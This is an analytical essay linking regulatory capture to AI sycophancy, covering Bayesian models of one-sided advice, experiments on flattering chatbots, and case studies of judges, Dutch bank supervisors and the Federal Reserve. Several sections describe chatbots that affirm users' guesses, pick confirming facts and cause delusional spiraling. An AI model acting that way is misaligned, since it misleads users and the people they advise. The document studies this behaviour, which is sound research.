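Random errors cancel out exactly only when good and bad banks are equally common. With 80 good banks and 20 bad ones, the same 10% error rate would put 26 banks under tight rules instead of 20. The direction of that shift depends on which kind of bank is rarer, so random errors would favor the industry only by coincidence, while a steady bias toward leniency would always favor it.

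The reputational motive may also be weaker with a chatbot. The regulator in Hakenes and Schnabel's model cannot ask for a simpler argument without revealing to people who affect his career that he did not understand the original. An official alone with a chatbot can ask for a simpler version as often as she likes, though the motive would return if she had to defend the chatbot's analysis to a committee.

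### Evidence that fits the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model an adviser that has no preferred conclusion at all. Their user has seen some initial data, d₀, and considers several hypotheses about what produced it. She picks one, h*, with a probability equal to her confidence in it, and mentions it to a chatbot. An impartial chatbot would ignore her guess and give her a new example from the world. The sycophantic chatbot gives her an example of the kind she would expect to see if h* were true. She takes this example, d₁, for a fresh observation and updates by Bayes' rule. Batista and Griffiths prove that

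average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀).

If we average over the guesses she might make and the examples she might get, her belief in any hypothesis h is the same after the conversation as before it.

The minister from the first example starts out 60% confident in the claim, so 60% of the time she suggests that it is true, and the chatbot then gives her a report supporting the claim with probability 0.7. The other 40% of the time she suggests that it is false, and gets a supporting report with probability 0.3. Overall, she gets a supporting report 54% of the time, which raises her confidence to 78%, and a contrary report 46% of the time, which lowers it to 39%, so her confidence still averages 60%.

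Unlike the average, each minister's belief moves closer to certainty as the reports accumulate. If 100 ministers start out 60% confident that a claim is true, about 60 will end up sure that it is true and about 40 sure that it is false. These numbers would be the same whether the claim was true or false. With an impartial chatbot, all 100 would approach the truth.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people recruited online, using a puzzle adapted from one the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. In this version, the rule was only that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence. A natural guess is that the numbers go up by two.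 The sequence 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the real rule, so it seems to confirm the guess, whereas 2-8-14 fits only the real rule and so rules the guess out.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
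| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions on how to choose, had much the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. Participants who got random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. They also lost most of their confidence, which was reasonable because most still had not found the rule.

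Some of the comparisons are weaker than they look in the table. The difference in discovery between the confirming and contradicting chatbots could easily be due to chance. About 16% of the random group never gave a final confidence rating, against 2% of the confirming group, so the people who remained may have differed between the two groups. The puzzle was also abstract and took most people about five minutes, with nothing at stake.

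A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to validate their thinking and make them feel intelligent, and 11.8% of them found the rule. Users of the ordinary chatbot did no better, so the harm may have come more from the choice of examples than from a flattering tone. The result also doesn't prove that training on human approval caused the harm. Batista and Griffiths point out that a chatbot may treat a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it. This would mislead the user in the same way, and removing every compliment from the chatbot's answers might not fix the problem.

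### Spirals in a long conversation

By early 2026 a group called the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases in which people came to hold outlandish beliefs with great confidence after long conversations with chatbots. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a model to find out whether sycophancy could cause this even in someone who reasons perfectly. The question in their model has two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe (H = 1, which is the truth) or dangerous (H = 0). Each round of conversation has four steps:

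1. The user states an opinion, H*, choosing between the two answers in proportion to how likely she thinks each is.
2. The chatbot privately collects two facts that bear on the question. Each points to the right answer with probability 0.6.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it replies sycophantically, and otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

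A sycophantic reply is the report ρ that makes

p(H = H* | ρ)

as large as possible. In other words, it is whatever would most increase the user's confidence in the opinion she has just stated, true or not. Chandra and colleagues stress that the chatbot has no goal of convincing her of either answer. If she becomes certain of one, that is a by-product of many separate replies. Her opinion influences the reply, the reply strengthens her opinion, and she then becomes more likely to state the same opinion again.

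They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven values of π and counted how often users became at least 99% sure of the false answer. Every user started at 50%. With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became that sure of the false answer. The rate was significantly higher even at π = 0.1, and it reached one half at π = 1. At that value the chatbot only validates, which gives users no information about the world, so they end up certain of whichever answer they voiced first. A chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled users less often at every level of π.

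Chandra and colleagues then prevented the chatbot from lying. Suppose the day's two facts are that a new study finds no link between vaccines and autism, and that one child had a severe allergic reaction. A truthful sycophant would tell a worried user about the allergic reaction. This restriction lowered the rate of false certainty, but the rate remained higher than with an impartial chatbot. An official could therefore still receive a misleading selection of facts from a chatbot that cites a genuine source for every statement.

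In these simulations the user naively assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues also modeled an informed user, who knows exactly how sycophantic replies work but has to estimate how common they are (π) as the conversation goes on. Informed users did much better than naive ones. PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* notes that the chart of informed users' results goes up only to 1.5%, compared with 60% on the chart for naive users. Konigsberg (2026) reran the model with 50 rounds in *The Sycophancy Externality*. He found false certainty in 44.5% of naive users at π = 0.8, but in no more than 0.2% of informed users at any value of π.

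This gap has a mathematical explanation. Someone who starts at 50% and correctly understands how her evidence was selected will become 99% sure of a falsehood no more than about one time in a hundred, however long she listens. For the informed user, this limit holds on average across the values of π she thinks possible. Nearly all of the naive user's risk therefore comes from misplaced trust.

Knowing about sycophancy did not fully protect the informed user. When π was between 0.1 and 0.5, she became certain of the false answer more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 0.5 the rate fell, because constant agreement is easy to notice. She was more at risk when the chatbot could only tell the truth than when it could lie, probably because selection among true facts is harder to detect. With a very sycophantic chatbot, she learned to ignore what it told her and her belief stayed near 50%,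 so she reached neither the false answer nor the true one.

Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist, so if she is vulnerable, it should not be surprising that real people are too. This argument is weaker for the naive user, who is ideal only in how she calculates probabilities. She is certain that the chatbot is impartial, and no amount of agreement from it can make her doubt this. A real person who was worse at probability but quicker to suspect that the chatbot was just agreeing with them could resist better than she does.

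Officials also pass on what they have learned, and Konigsberg extends the model to a third person who talks to the user afterwards and takes her for an ordinary honest source. At π = 0.8, this listener's average confidence in the truth was 9.8 points lower with a naive user, and 9.4 points lower with an informed one, than if a naive user had consulted an impartial chatbot. Konigsberg concludes that informed users protect themselves but hardly protect the people they talk to. Naive users, however, often pass on a falsehood they firmly believe, whereas informed users of a very sycophantic chatbot tend to be undecided, so their listeners mainly lose the chance to learn the truth from them.

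In the simulations, half of naive users escaped the spiral even when every reply was sycophantic, and users who started out more confident of the truth were less likely to be caught in it. Some readers have nevertheless treated the spiral as certain. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* calls it "structurally guaranteed" whatever the user's initial skepticism. A model of this kind proves that the spiral can happen and shows which conditions make it more or less likely. It can't show how often the spiral happens, because that depends on numbers that have to be measured in real conversations.

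Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they chose most of their numbers arbitrarily. For π they cite an estimate of 50 to 70% by Fanous and co-authors as a rough guide to actual chatbots. According to Batista and Griffiths, however, that study found sycophantic behavior in 58% of cases but a change from a right answer to a wrong one in only 15%. The higher figure therefore probably overstates how often a chatbot disregards the truth to please someone. But π may also rise over time. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes a later model by Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more sycophantic as the user grows more satisfied, which speeds up the spiral.

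All of these models also limit the listener to a single source. Hakenes and Schnabel's regulator reads one argument, and the chatbot users never ask anyone else. A minister with a skeptical deputy, a hostile newspaper and a court that reviews her decisions has other sources, unless she has stopped listening to them.

### Driving apart and pulling together

Sycophancy and a fixed slant can have the same effect on a single user, and we can tell them apart only when people with opposite views consult the same adviser. Suppose two ministers both trust the adviser, but one thinks the claim about the bank rule is 30% likely and the other thinks it is 70% likely, which gives odds of 3/7 and 7/3. As before, five supporting reports multiply the odds by 69, and five contrary reports divide them by 69.

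A sycophantic adviser gives each minister five reports for her own side. The first minister's odds fall to 3/7 ÷ 69, or about 0.006, and the second's rise to 7/3 × 69, or about 161. An adviser with a fixed slant toward the claim gives both ministers five supporting reports. The second minister again reaches 161, but the first now rises to 3/7 × 69, or about 30. Converted back into probabilities:

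| Advice | Minister who starts at 30% | Minister who starts at 70% | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| Sycophantic: five reports for each minister's own side | 0.6% | 99.4% | 99 points |
| Fixed slant: five supporting reports for both | 96.7% | 99.4% | 3 points |
| Impartial, claim false: one supporting report, four contrary | 3.3% | 15.5% | 12 points |

The sycophantic adviser drives the ministers apart, while the slanted one pulls them together. Both patterns can appear in an experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, define polarization as the gap between the average choices of people who initially leaned in opposite directions. They measure whether talking to a chatbot widens this gap or narrows it (depolarization).

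Impartial advice also narrows the gap, as the last row of the table shows, so a narrower gap is not enough to reveal a slant. A fixed slant makes people converge on the same view whatever the truth is, whereas good evidence makes them converge on the truth. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs questions with known answers, or a way to change the slant while keeping the facts the same. The ministers themselves would have trouble noticing a slant. They would eventually notice one strong enough to produce twenty supporting reports in a row, because an impartial adviser would do that less than once in a thousand times even if the claim were true. But a slant that let through an occasional contrary report could go unnoticed for much longer.

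Pulling officials' views together looks more like capture than driving them apart, since it moves officials of every opinion in one direction, and any party that benefits from that direction gains across the whole government. Driving views apart has no overall direction if officials' initial views are evenly balanced, but they often aren't. If most of an agency's staff came from the industry it regulates and already share its outlook, a sycophantic chatbot would make nearly all of them more confident in that outlook. The agency's average view would then move toward the industry's, even though the chatbot would have supported the opposite view just as readily if the staff had held it.

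## Evidence from judges, bank supervisors and the Federal Reserve

Mathematical models prove that one-sided advice can mislead a careful listener, but not that it has changed any real official's decisions. Field evidence is scarce because officials usually choose their own teachers, colleagues and friends. The closest thing to an experiment is an economics course for American judges, where the year a judge attended was partly due to chance.

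### An economics course for judges

In 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne started a two-week course for federal judges, the Manne Economics Institute. Judges studied supply and demand, property rights, monopoly, regulation and basic statistics. Manne was a prominent member of the law and economics movement, which evaluates legal rules mainly by whether they make the economy more efficient. Its early members often criticized labor and environmental regulation, partly because they thought industries could capture the regulators. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had taken the course.

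Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, compared how judges ruled before and after attending, using about 200,000 appeals court cases and about a million criminal sentences from trial courts.

Judges who already liked economics may have been keener to sign up, which would make the course look more influential than it was. Manne's way of filling places reduces this problem. He invited every federal judge and admitted them in the order they applied, partly because he expected critics to accuse him of recruiting judges whom particular donors had targeted. From 1977 until the late 1980s, more judges applied than the course could hold, and late applicants had to wait for another session. The appointing president's party did not predict which year a judge attended, although older judges tended to go earlier.

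The study compares judges on the same court who took the course in different years. Suppose Judge A took it in 1980 and Judge B in 1984. If A voted against agencies in 20% of cases before 1980 and in 38% just afterwards, while B went from 20% to 22% over the same period, the estimated effect is 18 − 2 = 16 percentage points. Comparing A with her own earlier record removes the influence of fixed traits, such as a lifelong distrust of regulators. Comparing her with B removes the effect of changes across the whole court, such as a new Supreme Court ruling. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so the two judges' cases should be similar.

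The method leaves out judges who never attended, because their rulings were already following a different path. It also measures only short-run effects, since B soon takes the course too. Ash, Chen and Naidu's 2024 manuscript gives these estimates:

| Outcome | Change after the course | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeals court opinions | Up about 0.3 standard deviations (about 0.5 before 1987) | No clear effect in the long run |
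| Votes against labor and environmental agencies | Up 16–17 percentage points | Votes may have begun to shift before the course |
| Conservative votes in labor and regulation cases | Up 30 points in the short run | Experts had coded only 5% of cases |
| Prison rather than a lighter sentence | Up about 6 points | Earlier trends could explain part of it |
| Length of sentence | Up about 20% | Depends more on the statistical method |

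The changes in language and in votes against agencies are large, at about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies). Ash and colleagues measured language by calculating how close an opinion's words were in meaning to terms such as "externality" and "transaction costs". Opinions did not become more statistical or more like law journal articles after the course, so judges seem to have adopted the concepts of economics without its quantitative methods.

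The result on votes against agencies matters most for capture. However, in three of the four versions of the analysis, judges were already moving against the agencies in the three years before they attended the course, so some may have enrolled because their views were changing. When the analysis allows each judge a separate trend, the early movement disappears and the jump after the course remains, but Ash and colleagues accept that they cannot fully rule out that judges enrolled for this reason. The result also does not appear when every case counts equally, which gives more weight to busy courts and later years.

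Ash and colleagues also roughly estimated the course's effect on the courts as a whole. They cautiously assumed that the course raised trained judges' conservative voting in labor and regulation cases by 5 points. With 40% of appeals judges trained, the overall effect would be 0.4 × 5 = 2 points. Conservative voting rose by about 20 points between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s, so the course could account for a tenth of the rise.

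The sentencing result is the most surprising, because the course said little about criminal law and economics does not clearly favor severity or leniency. Longer sentences might deter crime, but prison is expensive for taxpayers and prisoners' families. After the course, judges sent defendants to prison more often for non-drug crimes (up 8 points), while the rise for drug crimes was half as large and could have been due to chance. Ash and colleagues connect the difference to instructors such as Milton Friedman, who wanted to legalize drugs. If they are right, judges learned a general way of thinking and applied it to questions the course had hardly covered.

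### Taught or captured

Pro-business foundations and corporations paid for much of the course, including the judges' stay at a beachside hotel, and judges could bring their families. Manne later described writing to eleven major corporations with a pitch that emphasized antitrust, the law against monopolies and price-fixing. Within a few weeks, ten of them had given $10,000 each. But the evidence that the course had an effect is weakest for antitrust. Ash and colleagues had only about 100 usable antitrust cases, and most of their estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the study doesn't show whether the donors got the change they cared about most.

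The organizers and the judges regarded the course as education. Judges appointed by both parties praised it, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the Supreme Court justice, thanked it for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses". The lecturers included Paul Samuelson, a liberal, as well as Friedman, but this did not guarantee balanced lectures. George Priest, who taught on the course regularly, said that Manne kept liberal economists to topics far from their own work. According to a former director, Samuelson mostly talked about personal investing, and the economist Orley Ashenfelter explained how to predict wine quality from the weather, followed by a tasting.

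Ash and colleagues think judges would have seen through an openly biased course. They suggest that economics was persuasive because the lecturers had academic reputations to protect, so they had to report whatever their analysis found. They draw on a model by Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica, in which an adviser who must report every result honestly can still steer a listener who knows the adviser is biased, as long as the adviser chooses what to investigate.

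Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a regulation does more harm than good, and will strike it down only if the chance is at least 50%. An adviser picks a method that always indicates harm when the regulation is harmful, but also does so in three out of seven cases when it isn't. The method will indicate harm 30% + (3/7 × 70%) = 60% of the time. The judge knows this, so when the method indicates harm, she correctly puts the chance that the regulation is harmful at 30 ÷ 60, or 50%. She therefore strikes down the regulation 60% of the time, but would never have done so without the adviser. A course could have a similar effect by teaching judges which questions to ask about a regulation, even if every lecturer answered those questions honestly.

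This evidence doesn't show whether the judges were captured or had learned something from the course, since either would change how they ruled. Carpenter and Moss's second test also requires a shift away from the public interest, and a judge's earlier record is not a neutral standard for that. In a 1993 case, the EPA wanted local producers to pay for a new water supply after groundwater contamination. Judge E. Grady Jolly, who had taken the course, rejected the plan as "arbitrary and capricious". He may have stopped an agency from wasting money or let polluters avoid a fair bill. Even if Ash and colleagues had proved that the course caused rulings like his, readers would still have to decide which outcome was more common.

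Appeals and citations offer limited evidence about the quality of rulings. An earlier study by Michael Baye and Joshua Wright found that parties were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with economic training, which suggests that the judges had learned something useful. Ash and colleagues, however, found that other judges did not cite a judge's opinions more often after that judge took the course. Neither measure comes close to showing whether rulings serve the public interest. For example, a clear decision may attract few appeals and still be bad policy.

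The course also introduced judges to people they might not otherwise have met, and the center that ran it kept sending the judges material and inviting them to events. Republican-appointed judges who attended were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network, and the trial judges among them were more likely to be promoted to a higher court. Judges may have changed their rulings because the arguments convinced them, because they had made new friends or because they hoped for promotion. The study estimates the combined effect, so it can't separate education from Kwak's mechanisms or from ambition.

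### Dutch supervisors who say "we"

A survey of bank supervisors in the Netherlands directly measured their sense of belonging, the link missing from the court records. The Dutch central bank checks whether financial institutions are sound, and a second agency oversees how they do business. For *I just cannot get you out of my head* (2014), Veltrop and de Haan, who both worked at the central bank, sent an anonymous questionnaire to all staff who supervised the financial sector at the two agencies and analyzed 254 responses. About half of Dutch supervisors had come from the industry, and the average respondent had spent 4.9 years in it.

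Supervisors rated how much they agreed with a series of statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Six statements measured how much they identified with the financial sector, for example whether criticism of it felt like a personal insult and whether they usually said "we" when talking about it. The average score was 3.2, so most supervisors did not strongly see themselves as part of the industry. Four more statements measured how much they identified with their own profession, and the average score was 4.5.

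For performance, Veltrop and de Haan asked supervisors how their boss would rate them on statements such as "adequately completes assigned duties". The average was 6.1 out of 7. The links between these answers were as follows, where a coefficient of 0.18 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the first quantity went with a rise of 0.18 standard deviations in the second:

| Link | Coefficient |
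|---|---|
| Years in the financial sector and identification with it | 0.18 |
| Identification with the sector and performance | −0.17 |
| Identification with the profession and performance | 0.23 |

Veltrop and de Haan conclude that time in the industry leads supervisors to identify with it, which makes them worse at their job. This indirect effect is small, about −0.03 (0.18 × −0.17). By this estimate, an extra 6.4 years in finance (one standard deviation) would lower a supervisor's performance through identification by about 0.02 points on the seven-point scale.

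The negative link between identification and performance is also easy to miss in the raw answers. On its own, identification with the sector had a correlation of only −0.05 with performance, which is indistinguishable from zero. It became clearly negative once the researchers took professional identification into account. The published correlations explain why. Supervisors who identified with the sector also tended to identify with their profession (a correlation of 0.40), and those who identified with their profession rated themselves higher (0.22). Adjusting for professional identification alone gives

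(−0.05 − 0.40 × 0.22) ÷ (1 − 0.40²) ≈ −0.16.

The survey therefore suggests that, among supervisors equally attached to their profession, those more attached to the industry do slightly worse, but it is not evidence that supervisors who feel close to the industry do noticeably worse overall.

Performing "worse" in this study also has little to do with capture. Veltrop and de Haan write that former industry employees were more lenient, but their performance questions did not measure leniency. A supervisor who goes easy on banks can complete every duty his boss assigns, especially if the boss goes easy on them too. The self-ratings also correlated only weakly with supervisors' formal yearly evaluations (0.17). For evidence on actual decisions, Veltrop and de Haan cite Jeffrey Cohen's study of the US Federal Communications Commission from 1955 to 1974, which found that commissioners who had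 worked in the industry supported its interests more.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. People who like finance may stay in it longer before becoming supervisors, and supervisors who are struggling may start to feel that they belonged in their old job. Veltrop and de Haan tried to address this by using years in the industry as an instrument for how strongly supervisors identify with it. That works only if those years affect performance solely through identification, which is hard to believe, since people also learn how banks operate by working in them.

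### Professional identity as a safeguard

The survey's most useful result for agencies is that identifying with the industry was linked to worse performance mainly among supervisors who identified weakly with their own profession. The coefficients imply a link of −0.37 for supervisors whose professional identification was one standard deviation below average, and almost no link (−0.03) for those one standard deviation above it.

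People who tend to give high or low answers to every question can create a false link between two questionnaire ratings, but that habit does not easily explain why this link is strong in one group and absent in another. The result is still a correlation, and supervisors with a strong professional identity may also differ from their colleagues in experience, seniority or character.

Veltrop and de Haan recommend introductory courses, follow-up training and professional associations for supervisors. These are cheap and would probably do little harm, but it is unclear whether they work, because the researchers measured the professional identity that supervisors already had and did not try to strengthen it. They also cite supporting evidence from a 1979 study by William Berry, which found that state utility commissions with larger budgets and stricter recruitment, which he took as signs of professionalism,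 were less susceptible to capture.

They are more skeptical of rotating supervisors between posts to keep them from growing too close to the industry, because they say identification with the sector does not depend on how long someone has been a supervisor. But in their own regression table, longer service went with somewhat stronger identification (a coefficient of 0.14, unlikely to be due to chance), which weakly supports rotation.

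### Buiter's charge and Blinder's reply

A well-known accusation of capture without bribery concerns the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Buiter told a conference of central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2008 that the Fed had absorbed Wall Street's view of the world (*Central banks and financial crises*, 2008). He compared the Fed, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England since the start of the crisis a year earlier, and judged the Bank of England worst at handling the immediate emergency and the Fed worst at keeping the economy stable and preventing future crises.

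Buiter's main evidence was the Fed's interest rate policy. The Fed had cut its main rate by 3.25 percentage points in a year, including a 0.75-point cut decided at an unscheduled meeting on January 21, 2008. He argued that the only news that could have prompted this emergency cut was a fall in European share prices and the fear that it would spread. He added that the fall might have been partly due to one French bank selling a rogue trader's positions.

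He also criticized the terms of the Fed's loans to investment firms. Under two new lending programs, the bank that handled a firm's transactions also valued the securities that the firm pledged against its loan, so the bank had a reason to value them generously. The Fed had lent $29 billion in the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns, whose shareholders still received $10 a share. Buiter argued that in each case the Fed had better options and could have known it at the time. His explanation was that "the Fed listens to Wall Street and believes what it hears".

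Buiter conceded this is hard to prove from interest rates. Falling share prices make households poorer and may predict a recession, so a central bank that cared nothing for investors might also cut rates when shares fall. He thought the Fed's cuts were larger than these effects could justify, but he based this on historical judgment rather than a statistical test.

Buiter's comparison between central banks has a similar difficulty. He thought the Fed was more exposed to capture than the European Central Bank (ECB) because the Fed supervised banks and the ECB did not. But their legal duties also differed. The ECB had to put stable prices first, while the Fed also had to give weight to employment, which is a reason to cut rates further in a downturn. Buiter also suspected the ECB of accepting securities from Spanish banks at inflated values. If he was right, a central bank without supervisory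 duties could be generous to banks too.

The conference's organizers had asked Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice chair of the Fed, to respond. Macroblog's *Deep questions from Jackson Hole* (2008), a post from the Atlanta Fed, called his defense of the Fed as forthright as Buiter's attack. Blinder (2008) thought the Fed had done pretty well under the circumstances. He compared Buiter's view that the American economy needed a recession to the Depression-era advice to liquidate labor, stocks and farmers. He argued that the country could reduce its external deficit without a recession by combining a tighter budget with low interest rates, as it had done in the 1990s.

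Blinder also told the story of the boy who keeps his finger in a leaking dike until help arrives. In the discussion published by the Kansas City Fed (2008), a participant asked whether the boy was the Fed or the Treasury, and what he should do if a wave came before help arrived. Buiter later thanked Blinder in print for proving that one can be "both extremely funny and quite wrong on the substance".

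If Blinder was right that the Fed's response was sound, there were fewer mistakes for capture to explain, and the response did not cause the harm to the public that most definitions of capture require. Fed officials could still have shared Wall Street's outlook and made a sound decision for a bad reason.

Blinder had also criticized the Fed. In March 2008, according to Wrightson's *Blinder, Alan* (2008), he gave the former chairman Alan Greenspan "poor marks" for bank supervision. He said Greenspan had brushed off warnings about mortgage abuses, most notably from Edward Gramlich, a fellow member of the Fed's board.

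### Why the Fed overlooked the danger

The years before the crisis are better documented than the crisis itself. The Fed's policy committee transcribes its meetings and publishes the transcripts after five years. Golub, Kaya and Reay (2015) used these and other documents in *What Were They Thinking?* to work out why the Fed had paid so little attention to the risks in housing finance. They compared four explanations: capture, Greenspan's faith in free markets, unrealistic economic models and the Fed's own routines.

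Federal Reserve officials had heard about the risks. At a discussion of housing in June 2005, one staff economist warned that homes might be overpriced by as much as 20%, and the president of the Atlanta branch reported that his supervisors saw "an accident waiting to happen" in parts of Florida. Susan Bies, a board member, worried that lenders were selling risky mortgages on to investors. Yet several members called the staff's presentations comforting or reassuring, and by the end of the meeting even Bies said she was not overly concerned. Until 2007, the committee rarely mentioned subprime mortgages or the complex securities built on them, while words related to inflation usually came up hundreds of times in a meeting.

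Golub and colleagues found no evidence that officials had sold favors, though they noted that nobody would expect public documents to contain any. They considered cognitive capture much more plausible but hard to prove. Officials and bankers may share theories and standards of evidence without either group misleading the other.

In four of the Fed's regional reports from 2005 and 2006, they counted about seven contacts in manufacturing, construction and retail for every financial contact. This fits poorly with the idea that officials listened mainly to bankers. But the reports do not cover private conversations, and a few trusted bankers could have influenced officials more than many contacts in other industries.

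Greenspan believed that markets usually work better than regulation, and he told Congress in 2008 that he had been wrong to expect banks to protect their shareholders out of self-interest. But Golub and colleagues think "free-market ideology" is too simple an explanation. Greenspan warned publicly in 2005 that the failure of a leading derivatives dealer could cause losses throughout the market, and the committee debated at length whether there was a housing bubble.

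They describe a narrower set of shared assumptions: that the Fed should concentrate on inflation, that investors' self-interest limits risk better than regulation does, and that the Fed can repair the damage after a bubble bursts. Before he joined the Fed, Greenspan's successor, Ben Bernanke, had argued in academic papers that central banks should target inflation and not try to correct asset prices, so he cannot have learned that view from the bankers he later supervised.

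Economic models had a more indirect influence. By Golub and colleagues' count, almost two-thirds of top Fed officials had doctorates in economics by the later 2000s, but committee members seldom cited academic theories. The efficient markets hypothesis, which critics often blame for the crisis, never appears in the transcripts from 1996 to 2007. The staff's forecasts, however, depended on a formal model in which house prices affected the economy mainly by making consumers richer or poorer. The model did not include a chain of bank failures. Committee members agreed at least broadly with the staff's briefing book in more than 60% of their references to it. In September 2007, with the crisis under way, the Fed's research director admitted that much of what had happened in financial markets did not directly feed into the models.

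Meeting routines made it easy for the Federal Open Market Committee to pass over warnings. Members spoke in turn for about five minutes each, so they seldom built on one another's doubts, and the committee valued agreement highly. When Bies asked about the new mortgage securities in 2005, Greenspan then suggested a coffee break. The committee spent much of its time on the interest rate and the exact wording of its public statement. Senior staff from the bank supervision division attended only a handful of its meetings between 1996 and 2007.

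Routine may also help explain how the committee forgot an earlier warning. In 1998 the Fed arranged the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose huge borrowing and complex trades had alarmed the committee. Laurence Meyer, a board member, urged his colleagues to study the episode and said reporters had known more about the fund than he did. From 1999 to 2006, members mentioned it only twice in meetings, both times in passing.

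Golub and colleagues conclude that ideology, academic habits and routine all made it hard to sustain concern about the new risks, and that cognitive capture is consistent with all three. That makes capture difficult to test as a separate cause. Officials who had absorbed Wall Street's outlook would trust investors' self-interest, but so would economists who had read Bernanke's papers. Buiter's charge and the transcripts also concern different failings. Buiter accused the Fed of overreacting to bankers' fears after August 2007, while Golub and colleagues describe a committee that paid too little attention to finance before then. A shared outlook could produce both failings if officials stayed calm while bankers were calm and became alarmed when bankers did.

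### Intent behind a shared outlook

The evidence from judges, bank supervisors and the Fed indicates that an official's outlook can affect decisions without anyone buying them, but that a shared outlook need not determine the outcome. Where professional identity was strong, the link between industry loyalty and performance was much weaker, and members of the Fed's committee told their colleagues about their doubts over the mortgage market. None of the researchers had an independent measure of the public interest, so they could observe a change or a failing but could not prove that the public had lost what another party gained.

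Intent is hardest to identify in the Dutch survey. It involves no action by any bank, and most people who take a job in finance are not planning to become supervisors sympathetic to banks. The organizers, donors, lecturers and students of the judges' course may all have wanted different things, and corporations worried about antitrust probably did not intend the rise in prison sentences.

Buiter's account combines deliberate and unplanned influence. He thought that Wall Street had exaggerated the harm its losses would do to the wider economy because it wanted large rate cuts quickly, which is intentional lobbying. But he also thought that Fed officials had come to share the bankers' fears, which could have happened without anyone planning it. The transcripts can't show which kind of influence was at work, because they record what officials said to one another, not what bankers hoped to achieve.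 Carpenter and Moss's third test requires evidence from the interests seeking influence, such as donors' letters or banks' lobbying plans. Manne's recollection of how he raised money is the only evidence of that kind in any of these studies.

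## Experiments on AI advice that flatters the user

Researchers can randomly assign people to different chatbots, which they cannot do with a regulator's friends, so they can test directly whether sycophancy changes what people believe and do. The results so far seem to conflict. People who discussed a quarrel with an approving chatbot ended up more convinced that they had been right than people whose chatbot disapproved. But when people made economic decisions, a chatbot that favored their initial leanings still moved them away from those leanings.

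### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models from seven developers endorse what a user has done or plans to do. They gave the models 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 descriptions of harmful acts (such as forging a signature), and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong.

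They report that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% appears to be a gap in percentage points, since it matches the average of three results. On general requests, models endorsed the action about 48 points more often than people, who endorsed it 39% of the time. Models also endorsed 51% of the Reddit posters and 47% of the harmful acts.

The rates count only answers that clearly took a side, which for the typical model was 885 of the 3,027 answers to general requests. The Reddit figure is also hard to interpret on its own, because the forum had ruled against every poster. A model that judged the disputes at random would have endorsed half the posters, so 51% could reflect poor judgment as well as flattery.

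In a letter to *Science* quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University also criticizes the human baseline, objecting that online comments and expert answers may not reflect real social life, where people flatter one another too. Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that they chose judges with no stake in the dispute because users often treat AI as a neutral outside opinion. They left open whether people close to the user would have been more agreeable than strangers. For a minister, the natural comparison is an aide whose career depends on her, and such an aide may agree with her very often.

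Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 adults in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes and read a reply that either approved of their conduct or criticized it. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own past with an approving or disapproving chatbot for eight rounds. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologize or make amends. The table shows how much the average rating differed between the approving and disapproving AI:

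| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The live chat is closest to ordinary use and had the smallest effects, though a full point on a seven-point scale is still large for one conversation. The conflicts were fairly minor by design, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper. The effects also appeared in the letters participants wrote to the other person. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

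Participants trusted the approving AI's competence 6 to 8% more and its integrity 6 to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to return to it. Labeling a reply as coming from an AI rather than a human reduced participants' trust in it but not its effect on their judgment. A warm tone did not strengthen that effect.

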